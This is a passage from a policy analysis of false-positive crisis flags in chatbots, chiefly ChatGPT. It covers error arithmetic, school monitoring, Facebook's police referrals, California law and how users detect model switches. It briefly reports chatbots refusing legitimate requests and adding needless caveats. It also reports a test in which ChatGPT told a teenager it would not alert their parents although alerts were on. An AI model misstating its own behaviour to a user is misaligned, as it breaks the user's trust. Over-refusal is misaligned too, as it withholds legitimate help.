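OpenAI's more recent system cards mostly report the same kind of figures. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, includes a test of long conversations with a simulated user. On self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no corresponding rise in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. Two months later, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported compliance in simulated self-harm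 conversations of roughly 99% for OpenAI's newer models and 86% for an earlier one. The 91%, 90% and 99% figures probably come from different tests, so they may not show a trend.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the larger voice model scores 96% on self-harm and 90% on mental health in tests on difficult recordings from real users. OpenAI says these results are "not prevalence weighted", so they don't reflect how often problems occur in normal use.

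One newer figure does come from a broad sample of everyday conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. It predicted that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. Again, this is an error rate for what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI adds that the labels "may be limited in their precision", especially for rare behaviour, a difficulty that also affects crisis flags.

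OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to measuring false alarms. It reports fewer unnecessary refusals in tests with legitimate requests, especially on sensitive or easily misread topics, and also fewer needlessly judgmental caveats. A test like this could detect ChatGPT refusing to help the novelist with pacing. But OpenAI charts the results for the model as a whole, and refusing a request in a test is different from flagging a user. ChatGPT might answer the novelist's question fully and still write a safety summary about it.

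### How one published rate fits very different errors

The chance that a flag is right depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, the share of users who are really in the condition it looks for. Together they determine precision, the share of flagged cases that are real cases:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

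The top of the fraction is the share of all users whom the classifier rightly flags. The bottom is that share plus the share it wrongly flags. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones, as happened in the phone study.

OpenAI makes the same point in its October footnote on tolerating false positives, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test "may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". Suppose such a test has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million people, it finds 90 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags about 1,000 who are well, so about 8% of its positive results are correct. OpenAI estimates that the same share of messages, one in 10,000, shows possible signs of psychosis or mania.

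For ChatGPT, outsiders don't have the classifier's error rates. They have one published percentage and can only work backwards from it. Suppose that the 0.15% is a raw flag rate, so that the system flagged 1.2 million of 800 million users in a week, and that its sensitivity is 90%. The flag rate is the bottom of the fraction above, and solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

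The result depends heavily on specificity. Both error rates here are assumptions, and the counts are rounded.

| | Specificity 99.99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Users really in crisis | 1,240,000 | 440,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 1,120,000 | 400,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| In crisis but missed | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of flags that are false | 7% | 67% |

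The same published figure is consistent with both columns, even though a flagged user is almost certainly in crisis in one and two in three flagged users are not in crisis in the other. The columns differ in specificity by 0.09 percentage points, and no one outside OpenAI can tell which is closer to the truth. OpenAI notes that "even small differences" in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers significantly.

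The assumed sensitivity affects the number of wrong flags much less than the number of missed cases. If the classifier caught only half of the people in crisis, the first column would still contain about 80,000 wrong flags, but the number of people missed would rise from 120,000 to more than a million. Someone worried about wrong flags therefore needs different figures from the company than someone worried about missed cases.

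If the published rate is a raw flag rate, the wrong flags can't outnumber all the flags, so specificity must be at least 99.85%. On average, a user who is not in crisis therefore has at most about a one in 670 chance of being wrongly flagged in any given week. That is reassuring for people in general, but the novelist suspects that they have already been flagged, so they need to know the chance that a flagged user is not in crisis. The table shows that this could be 7% or 67%.

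For psychosis and mania, the same calculation depends even more on specificity. The rate of 0.07% comes to 560,000 flagged users. A specificity of 99.9% would produce about 800,000 false flags, more than the total, so the specificity must be higher. At 99.95%, around 71% of the flags would be false, and at 99.99%, about 14%.

All of this assumes that 0.15% is a raw flag rate, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it is. The company may already have corrected the estimate for the system's errors. If so, 1.2 million users really do show these signs, and 7% of flags would be false at the higher specificity and about 43% at the lower.

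OpenAI also doesn't say whether the system that produces these estimates is the one that changes how ChatGPT responds to a user. If OpenAI separates the two, as Slingshot AI does with Ash, its estimate might come from a slow, thorough model reading a sample of chats, while a faster classifier with a lower threshold decides how ChatGPT responds in live ones. The number of users ChatGPT treats as in crisis could then be well above or below 1.2 million. If the chat model becomes cautious without a classifier triggering it, there may be no flag to count.

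### From a rate to a person

Even a perfectly accurate error rate would not show whether the novelist's flag is wrong. The argument needs only a few steps:

1. A rate is a number of cases divided by the size of a group.
2. Exchanging one member of the group for another among the cases leaves the rate unchanged.
3. Any error rate between 0% and 100% is therefore compatible with the novelist's flag being wrong and with its being right.
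4. So the rate alone can't establish which of the two is true.

If a chatbot flags ten users, including the novelist, and three of those flags are wrong, the error rate is 30%. There are 120 possible groups of three wrongly flagged users, and 36 of them include the novelist. The error rate is the same for every group, so it alone doesn't show whether the novelist was wrongly flagged.

A weekly figure also can't show whether the same users are wrongly flagged each week. Suppose a system wrongly flags 800,000 people a week, or 0.1% of its users. If the mistakes are random, about 5% of users who are not in crisis would get at least one wrong flag over a year. But the system could also be flagging the same people every week because of what they write about. Someone who spends a year on a novel about suicide should worry more about this second possibility.

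This argument correctly shows that a rate can't identify a wrongly flagged person, but the rate can still be useful to that person as evidence.

### What better statistics could do

If OpenAI published the precision of its flags, someone who knew they had one could at least learn how likely it was to be wrong. In the example of ten users, the novelist's flag has a 30% chance of being wrong, provided nothing else distinguishes them from the other nine. If that chance were 67%, the company would have little excuse for treating a flag as settled, and the figure would support a user who disputed one, which is reason enough to publish it.

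High precision would be harder to interpret fairly. If 93% of flags are correct, a company that rejected every complaint unread would usually be right, but it would be wrong about all 80,000 wrongly flagged people in the first column of the table. Each of them would hear that their flag was probably correct. These odds also help only people who know they were flagged, since everyone else would learn only the small chance that they had been.

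Breaking the figures down by type of conversation would give odds that better fit the novelist's situation. Suppose that 60,000 of the 1.2 million flags came from fiction and that 50,000 of those were wrong. The overall share of false flags would still be 7%, but 83% of the flags on fiction would be false, compared with under 3% of the rest. A novelist who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the flag was probably right, even though most flags on fiction would be wrong.

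Breakdowns become less reliable as the groups get smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that bad replies were so rare in trials on live users that the measurements had wide error bars. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on difficult mental health tests. It seemed to do slightly better with real users, but with little statistical confidence. A figure for a group as small as crime novelists writing in Welsh would be far less certain. Some breakdowns would also require the company to work out users' diagnoses or disabilities, which many users would dislike more than a wrong flag. If the company kept dividing the groups, it would eventually reach a single user and have to examine that user's case directly.

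OpenAI's August card includes separate tests for users under 18, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a compliance score of 98.7% on self-harm. These tests also grade replies in difficult cases, so a teenager can't use them to judge whether a flag was correct.

### Audits and appeals

A more practical objection to focusing on individual cases is that outside audits might protect more people than appeals would. An appeal helps someone who knows they were flagged and has the energy to contest it. An auditor can find a fault that affects thousands of people who never noticed it, and the company can then fix it for all of them.

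Outsiders can learn a lot about how a chatbot handles crises by testing it. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, Raj reports on tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026. Clinical experts had decided that the replies to 201 of these prompts should include crisis resources. After the launch, 74% of those replies offered any medical resource, down from 77%, and the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The testers also created more than a dozen teen accounts linked to parents' accounts, and used them to make explicit statements about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. No parent account received an alert within an hour.

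OpenAI disputed the finding on alerts, saying that parental controls can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced timely alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The system may therefore consider an account's history, which would matter to anyone whose history contains a mistake. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published the same day, gave figures such as time spent on ChatGPT and how often teenagers stopped after a reminder to take a break. The audit therefore produced more useful information about alerts, even if OpenAI's objection explains some of the failures.

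The institute was looking for missed crises. An audit that counted only those could push a company towards more false alarms. An auditor could use the same method to look for false alarms, with 200 prompts from invented novelists, nurses and bereaved parents, after experts had agreed that none of the prompts called for crisis resources. Inventing the users would avoid much of the uncertainty about what real users were feeling, though invented users may write more neatly than real ones.

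If a company could afford only one of the two, an audit would probably prevent more wrong flags, but it wouldn't correct mistakes the system had already made. Suppose auditors showed that ChatGPT misreads fiction, and OpenAI retrained it. A safety summary that describes a novelist as suicidal could remain in use until it expired, unless OpenAI also removed the summaries the old model had written. People with unusual cases would gain least from an audit, because auditors test for the mistakes they can imagine.

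### California's count of referrals

The first official figures on crisis referrals may come from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition may cover a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

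The report must state how many times in the previous calendar year the operator issued a notification referring a user to a crisis service. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from responding in prohibited ways. The office will publish data from the reports.

The law requires a count of notifications, so ten people who each see one produce the same total as one person who sees ten. It doesn't require the number of users or conversations, so the required figures can't be used to calculate a rate. The total mixes false alarms with real cases and leaves out people the system missed. It also doesn't cover other consequences of a flag, such as a switch to another model, a guarded reply or a safety summary.

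Yearly changes in the total will be hard to interpret. The total could rise because more people are in distress, because the chatbot has more users, or because the operator lowered its threshold. It could fall because the operator showed the banner less often during long conversations. Two companies with equally accurate classifiers could therefore report very different totals.

It isn't clear what operators have to count. The law requires a referral when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the novelist expressed none of these on their own behalf. Read strictly, the law might not have required the banner, but an operator that could tell the novelist wasn't speaking for themselves would not have shown it. The law also doesn't specify whether a helpline number in the chatbot's own reply counts as a notification, or whether the total should include users outside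 California.

Hanson expects operators to struggle to produce accurate reports because language models miss indirect signs of suicidal thinking. That criticism seems slightly off for California's count, since an operator with a terrible classifier can still correctly count the banners it showed. The problem arises when someone reads the total as the number of people in crisis.

An operator also can't add an estimate of its errors to this report, because the law limits the report to the listed information and prohibits identifiers or personal information about users. A company that wanted to publish its false-positive rate would have to do so elsewhere.

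The ban on personal information is still a good rule. Without it, a state office could hold a list of people software had flagged as suicidal, including those flagged by mistake. If the list leaked, an employer or relative might believe it, and people listed by mistake would have to prove they had not been suicidal. Removing names might not be enough, because details such as a town, an age and a date can identify a person.

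The rule applies to what operators report to the state. It doesn't prevent a company from telling the novelist about their own flag, so it doesn't justify keeping users uninformed.

### Calls for regular reporting

People outside the companies have long asked for more complete figures. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024 and has called on technology companies to disclose more. Adler also warned that companies tend to publish information that makes them appear to have the problem under control. Raicu points to the subtitle of OpenAI's October post, which announced a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards. A company that writes its own report can lead with a figure like this and leave out how often its flags are wrong.

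Even the critics mostly ask about missed cases. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media asks how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one when it should. These are reasonable questions, given what the institute later found. A parent who receives an alarming message about a child's short story would also want to know how often alerts are mistaken.

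OpenAI seems able to report more often, since it says in its card for the voice models that its monitoring systems allow it to measure prevalence. Yet NPR was still relying on the October 2025 estimate in August 2026. Frequent reports would also need stable definitions. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, and in July 2026 it said that changes to its methods had made it infeasible to fairly check the predictions in its previous card. A company could address this by using both the old and new methods for one reporting period.

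The most valuable addition to the published figures would be the precision of the flags that change the service, with a statement of what counts as a real case. Combined with the number of flagged users, it would show how many people the system had flagged wrongly, and outsiders would no longer have to guess at specificity. Reviewers who checked 1,000 randomly chosen flags could estimate the share of false ones to within about three percentage points, and 50 flags would be enough to tell a share of 7% from one of 67%. They could judge only whether the text supported the flag, not whether the person was really in crisis.

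The drawback is that someone has to read conversations that may be among the most private a user has ever had. OpenAI could limit the review to people who allow it to use their chats, as it did when testing GPT-5.6. But these people may write about different things from those who opt out, who could easily include a novelist protecting an unpublished manuscript.

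## What a wrongly flagged user loses

Even an accurate count of wrong flags would not show how serious each mistake was. A novelist who closes an unneeded banner loses a few seconds, but mistakes by other monitoring systems have sent police to a teenager's home.

### When a change counts as a loss

Degraded service means that a flag causes a user to get less than an unflagged user would. For example, ChatGPT might ask how the novelist is feeling and leave out the advice on the final scene. A gentler answer to the novelist's question about pacing doesn't count as degraded service if it gives the same advice.

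Many changes are harder to classify. One test is whether a user in the same position who is not in crisis would have chosen the change, knowing what the flag changed and what the service would otherwise have provided. The same position includes the same purpose, such as a nurse's need for a precise dose. The test excludes people in crisis because they may reject help they need.

The same change can be a loss for one user and not for another. Someone who only wants a correct answer would probably accept a switch to a more careful model that gives one, but the subscriber who was paying for GPT-4o did not. A company can't ask every user, but it could show novelists a flagged and an unflagged reply to the same question and ask which they prefer. OpenAI did something similar when it compared replies with and without safety summaries, but it used ordinary chats, where a summary should rarely matter.

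The answer can also depend on when the user chooses. Someone annoyed by a crisis banner today might still have picked a chatbot that shows too many, because they may need one someday. People buy smoke alarms knowing that burnt toast will set them off. The purchase is sensible, but they still lose sleep when a false alarm goes off at 3 a.m. The test therefore applies to the particular change. Whether the loss is worth imposing depends on how much good the flags do for other people.

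### Seven consequences in order of severity

| Consequence | What it takes to undo | Documented | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | Dismissing it | ChatGPT gives teenagers crisis resources they don't need | Users learn to ignore helpline numbers |
| Changed tone or model | A new chat or another model, if the user notices | Subscribers complained about switches they couldn't prevent | Worse advice that the user never recognises as such |
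| Refused material | Rephrasing or looking elsewhere | Chatbots refuse some legitimate requests, though not necessarily because of a crisis flag | A nurse or carer goes without safety information |
| Paused conversation | Waiting or answering a question | Some assistants won't continue until the user tells them more | A user loses help in the middle of urgent work |
| Stranger reading the chat | Impossible | School software showed students' private writing to reviewers and, by accident, to reporters | A similar leak of chatbot conversations |
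| Alert to family | An explanation, which may not repair the harm | A school alert about self-harm reportedly outed a student to relatives | Punishment or violence at home |
| Police welfare check | Impossible | Officers questioned a girl about an old poem | An arrest or shooting during the visit |

The order is approximate, since a teenager with a violent father may fear a message home more than a visit from the police. But the first four consequences involve only the user and the chatbot. In the last three, another person learns something about the user and will still know it even if the judgement is later corrected.

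In Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, though clinical experts had judged that none warranted one. Some of those replies may not have included a helpline number, because the institute counts some referrals to doctors as resources. The institute worries that teenagers who see too many referrals will stop reading them, but it didn't test this.

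Pauses are less familiar to ChatGPT users. The institute has seen other assistants stop until the user provides more information, and legislators have proposed a mandatory pause. How much a user who isn't in crisis loses depends on whether the chatbot accepts their answer.

OpenAI already uses human review before alerting a Trusted Contact. A reviewer may stop a mistaken alert, but has to read what the user wrote to do so. There is little public evidence on how often chatbots wrongly flag users, and the best records come from schools.

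### False alarms in schools

Thousands of American school districts use software to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. One supplier, Gaggle, covers about six million students. Its algorithm scans for signs of problems such as self-harm, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to a human reviewer, and Gaggle alerts the school if the reviewer thinks the problem might be serious (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*).

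Gaggle sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds as nonissues, including more than 200 from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis of public records (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) gives examples. One student wrote "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs, and another had to explain that "I wanted to kill" referred to a fly.

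Gaggle says its staff check flagged material for false positives before reporting it, so these alerts had apparently passed human review. A reviewer who sees only a screenshot may lack the context that a teacher has. Still, two-thirds isn't the error rate for crisis flags alone, because Gaggle also looked for drugs, weapons and nudity. The figure is also a poor guide to ChatGPT, because the records date from 2023 and 2024 and many of the alerts seem to have come from keywords, whereas a current language model can read the whole conversation.

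Other districts have published or released some figures, but few reveal whether the alerts were right.

| District | Alerts | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | About 800 nonissues; 18 incidents reported to police |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment | Many serious, many false; no count of either |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year, 281 of them for suicide | The district doesn't measure effectiveness |
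| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to a case under the Baker Act, which lets the authorities force a mental health evaluation on someone who poses a danger. These cases involved 72 children, but the total doesn't show how many were in danger. Any who were wrongly flagged would have lost far more than a child who only spent a few minutes in a principal's office.

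At the Vancouver school district's arts school, about one student in four wrote something that triggered an alert. One of them, Bryn Foster, had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. This fits the worry that fiction attracts false alarms, though arts students may differ from others in more than what they write. Research can also trigger false alarms. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024) reports that a Missouri administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class.

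Some losses were hard to reverse. In Lawrence, the software Gaggle mistook photographs for nudity and deleted them from students' accounts. The students could prove the mistake because they had their own copies. When Suzana Kennedy, a former co-editor of the student newspaper, requested records of what Gaggle had flagged, Gaggle blocked the school's reply.

Alerts also exposed private writing. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents that included names and had no password protection. The screenshots may have outed at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

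A New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* describes a mistaken police visit to a girl whom monitoring software had flagged as being at urgent risk of self-harm. Her parents woke her so that three officers could question her. The officers concluded within minutes that she had typed a poem she wrote years earlier, but the visit had already done harm. Her mother called it "one of the worst experiences of her life".

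Nine current and former Lawrence students sued their district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches. Judge Kathryn Vratil has since narrowed the case, dismissing the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because the policy no longer applied to them (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, 2026). She also dismissed claims against school officials because of qualified immunity, which shields officials unless they violated a clearly established right (Bloomberg Law, *Kansas School District Officials Shed AI Free Speech Suit*).

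The students' main victory so far is over access to records. The judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees after it delayed answering their requests about its switch from Gaggle to another monitoring service (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). A jury trial is due in January 2027. A lawsuit can be a slow remedy, and some of the students had left school before a court could decide whether the monitoring was lawful.

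### Facebook's calls to the police

Facebook began using machine learning in 2017 to find posts by people who might be suicidal. At first it raised too many false alarms, because people often write things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that engineers improved the classifier by training it on posts that users had reported and reviewers had then cleared. They could do this only because the reviewers had recorded which reports were mistaken.

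Trained Facebook staff reviewed the flagged posts and could show the user support options or, in serious cases, call the local authorities. By November 2018, Facebook's automated monitoring had led to 3,500 of these calls in a year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Facebook said that, for privacy reasons, it didn't track the outcomes of the calls, so it can't have known how many of the people needed help, although Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described a similar total as people "who needed help".

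The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) examined four police reports. In South Carolina, Facebook helped officers find a man who was streaming a suicide attempt. In two other cases, Facebook called after officers had already reached the person, and one of the two people died. The fourth report concerned an Ohio woman who had posted that she would kill herself when she got home. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but a police officer told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody.

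It is unclear whether the Ohio case was a false positive, because the post was explicit and people in danger sometimes deny that they are. But the case shows that a user's own account may count for little after a flag has reached the police.

The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes an older and clearer mistake, though one made by a person. An acquaintance mistook song lyrics on Alicia Raimundo's Facebook page for a suicidal message, and as a result police spent two hours with her in a New York hotel room and took away her sharp objects. She had attempted suicide years before but wasn't struggling that day.

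The worst documented harms from schools and Facebook could also result from a chatbot's flags, but they do not describe what ChatGPT does as long as OpenAI continues not to refer self-harm cases to the police.

### Parental alerts under California's SB 1119

California is adding alerts to families to state law through Senate Bill 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Its rules on crisis responses take effect in July 2027. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*.

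The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. The operator must then notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline, or both. An operator that provides the helpline route doesn't have to alert a parent at this stage. If it does, it must tell the child. The duty to notify a parent doesn't apply if the alert would risk serious harm to the child.

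Requiring operators to tell the child about an alert helps, because the teenager can at least explain to a parent that, for example, the flagged messages were part of a short story. But the law doesn't provide a way to dispute the alert or require anyone to send the parent a correction. Operators must provide a way to report child safety incidents, and the state's attorney general must open a complaint channel by 2028. Both might receive complaints about mistaken alerts, but the law doesn't require either of them to decide whether an alert was right.

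A child can sue if a violation of certain parts of the law causes actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. An operator might be liable for failing to tell the child about an alert, but probably not for misjudging the threat if it followed the procedure.

A mistaken alert could also leave a lasting record. After notifying a parent, the operator must save any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm. It must keep the conversation for at least three years and can't delete the child's account in that time. An operator could argue that a misread story indicates no risk, but it would have little reason to after sending the alert. The saved conversation might at least help the child prove what they wrote. The law also requires operators to turn off lasting memory for children by default, but it exempts information needed for their safety, which would probably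 cover a safety summary.

Parents currently have little way to check an alert themselves. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that ChatGPT's parental controls don't let them read a teenager's chats, and the alerts that Common Sense Media received included a topic but not the time of the conversation. The teenager may have to show the parent the chat to clear up the mistake, and so lose more privacy.

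### The case for accepting many false positives

The argument for showing a helpline message when in doubt is that an unneeded one takes a moment to dismiss, while missing someone in danger may end in a death. If a company can't tell the novelist from someone in danger, it should therefore show both of them the number. Facebook took the same view when it said it had chosen to "err on the side" of offering help.

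A little arithmetic makes the argument precise. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is in crisis, *B* the average benefit of the response to someone who is, and *C* its average cost to someone who isn't. The response does more good than harm when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The company can therefore accept up to *B* ÷ *C* false alarms for every real case. Suppose an unneeded helpline message does one unit of harm, a death does a million, and the message prevents a death in one real case in 10,000. Then *B* is 100, and the company can show the message to 100 people who don't need it for each person who does. These numbers are invented, but the message would still be worthwhile under many others.

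Real systems miss people who need help. In one part of Common Sense Media's test, an account registered to a 13-year-old sent 450 prompts, and psychiatrists had judged that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on its topic. Tech Times UK put that result in the headline of *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), but it isn't a detection rate, because all the prompts came from one account and few parents would want 251 alerts about one child.

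The tests on new accounts are more worrying because they produced no alerts. Testers posing as a 14-year-old girl repeatedly asked for a plan to end her life. OpenAI says it has committed to alerting parents within an hour once accounts are linked. The delay in activating new links may not explain every failure.

Alerts can also bring help in time, and anyone arguing against false positives has to consider such cases. A school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, couldn't reach a student's parents, so she drove to the home and found pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that this changed her mind about how effective the monitoring program could be.

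By the same arithmetic, the company can accept fewer false alarms when the response is severe. Suppose a police visit harms someone who isn't in crisis as much as 1,000 unneeded helpline messages would, and prevents a death in one real case in 500. Its benefit per real case is then 2,000 units, 20 times that of the message, but each false alarm does 1,000 units of harm, so the company can accept only two for each real case. A threshold that suits a helpline message could therefore be far too low for a call to the police.

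The benefit is also uncertain. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 report on the subject for the research organisation RAND, told them that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. If nobody can respond properly to an alert, *B* is small even when the crisis is serious.

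### Users who stop confiding

A false alarm can also help cause a chatbot to miss a later crisis, an effect the calculation so far leaves out because it treats each false alarm as a single event. A person who gets a helpline number for mentioning a bad week may decide not to mention the next one. If they later fall into crisis, their messages may contain nothing for the chatbot to flag.

Even a small effect would matter. In the helpline example, suppose 5% of wrongly flagged users later fall into crisis, and a tenth of those hide it because of the earlier flag. Each false alarm then does another half unit of harm, and the acceptable number of false alarms per real case falls from 100 to about 67. If each false alarm also made ten other users equally guarded, the number would fall to about 15.

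Most of the evidence that monitoring deters students from looking things up consists of warnings and personal accounts. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) warned that monitoring could make students hesitate to search for resources they need. At Lawrence High, students ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" After learning about the monitoring software, Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A Vancouver counsellor who valued the alerts said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

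None of this evidence shows how many people stop asking for help, or whether they find it elsewhere. The RAND report found little evidence of either benefits or risks from school monitoring. Schools also differ from chatbots because a student may have to use a school laptop, while an adult can switch to another chatbot. Switching might protect the user's privacy, but the next chatbot could be worse at handling a crisis.

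Monitoring can also encourage someone to speak. Near Seattle, a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked wrote messages knowing that the monitoring software Gaggle would show them to a staff member. A former superintendent called the messages the student's way of asking for help. Some chatbot users might also confide more if they knew a person could step in.

The harm may depend largely on whether users know, before they confide, that the chatbot can alert someone. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a teenager that it wouldn't contact their parents, although parental notifications were on. An alert after that promise would give the teenager good reason to say less next time, even if the alert was correct.

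A company could study the effect of a wrong flag by comparing users whose flags reviewers had judged mistaken with similar, unflagged users, to see how often each group later raised personal problems. It couldn't rely on the number of flags alone, because users who had learned to hide a crisis would look the same as users who had recovered.

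## How a user could learn of a flag

Users who stop confiding in a chatbot after a false alarm at least suspect that something happened. Others may never find out, because they have no documented way to see a safety summary and can't tell from a guarded reply what caused it.

### Change, cause and content

A company can tell a flagged user three separate things:

- The change: the service is different, for instance because another model wrote a reply.
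- The cause: a crisis flag led to that change.
- The content: what the flag marks, such as signs of suicidal intent or of mania.

Suppose the novelist was using GPT-4o in autumn 2025 and noticed a small label naming GPT-5 under a reply. The label shows only that the model changed. The user who posted *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* on OpenAI's forum saw such a label while the menu still showed GPT-4o, and couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had switched models or mislabelled the reply.

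If the novelist then wrote in to ask, customer support might give "safety routing" as the cause, as it did to the subscriber who wanted to lock chats to GPT-4o. But the router covered emotional topics as well as acute distress, so the novelist still wouldn't know whether it had treated the chapter as a suicide plan or just as sad.

The flag's content matters most in a dispute because it determines which evidence is relevant. A user could answer a suicide flag by pointing out that the dead man in their messages is a fictional character, but that would not rebut a flag for mania, which might be based on forty excited messages sent between midnight and dawn.

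Telling users about a flag is of little use if nobody deals with their replies. In August 2026, some ChatGPT subscribers learned in stages about a restriction, though it concerned account security and not a crisis. One of them wrote in the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* that a smaller model had been answering for four days without notice. Then a banner appeared saying that someone else might be using the account. The subscriber denied this and followed all the instructions, but still couldn't get the better model back. In a related thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a reply apparently from OpenAI staff explained that account activity could limit access, but gave no details of the checks.

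### Noticing a different answer

On 14 September, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from Instant to Thinking models, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). It remains unclear whether emotional distress can trigger a switch.

Some users notice a model switch because the answers read differently. LyraHalewick, in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, reported a sudden shift in tone and style on 29 April 2026. The data behind the replies supported this, as they listed GPT-5.4 Thinking instead of the GPT-5.5 Thinking LyraHalewick had selected. But LyraHalewick is a translator who works with tone professionally, and the shift affected every reply for about two weeks, whereas a safety switch may affect only one. A single model's answers also vary, and OpenAI updates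 its models often, so one stiff reply about a death scene is weak evidence of a flag.

People who suspect a lasting switch can test for it more systematically. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". Each model favours certain answers, and Parikh recorded how often 94 models gave each one. Forty answers were then enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time. Of 96 services that offered models under their developers' names, 92 matched the advertised model. One service advertised Llama 4 Maverick but was running Gemma 4, a model from another company.

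This method wouldn't catch a switch to the safety model that lasts only one message. "Name a sound" isn't a sensitive request, so the ordinary model would presumably answer all forty questions. The tester would also need a profile of the safety model to compare against. ChatGPT adds its own instructions to every conversation, and even a one-line instruction reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points in Parikh's tests.

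### Asking the chatbot which model is active

When subscribers complained about the router, Nick Turley promised, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that ChatGPT would tell them which model was active if they asked. But a language model can't reliably find its own name by inspecting itself. It answers from its training and the app's instructions, and both can be wrong or out of date.

Several studies have tested how well models identify themselves:

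- Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to trick 16 models into misidentifying themselves, by hiding the question in stories, puzzles and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from almost none to 82%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano was near zero, and Krishna and Jain expect models to cope adequately with a direct question.
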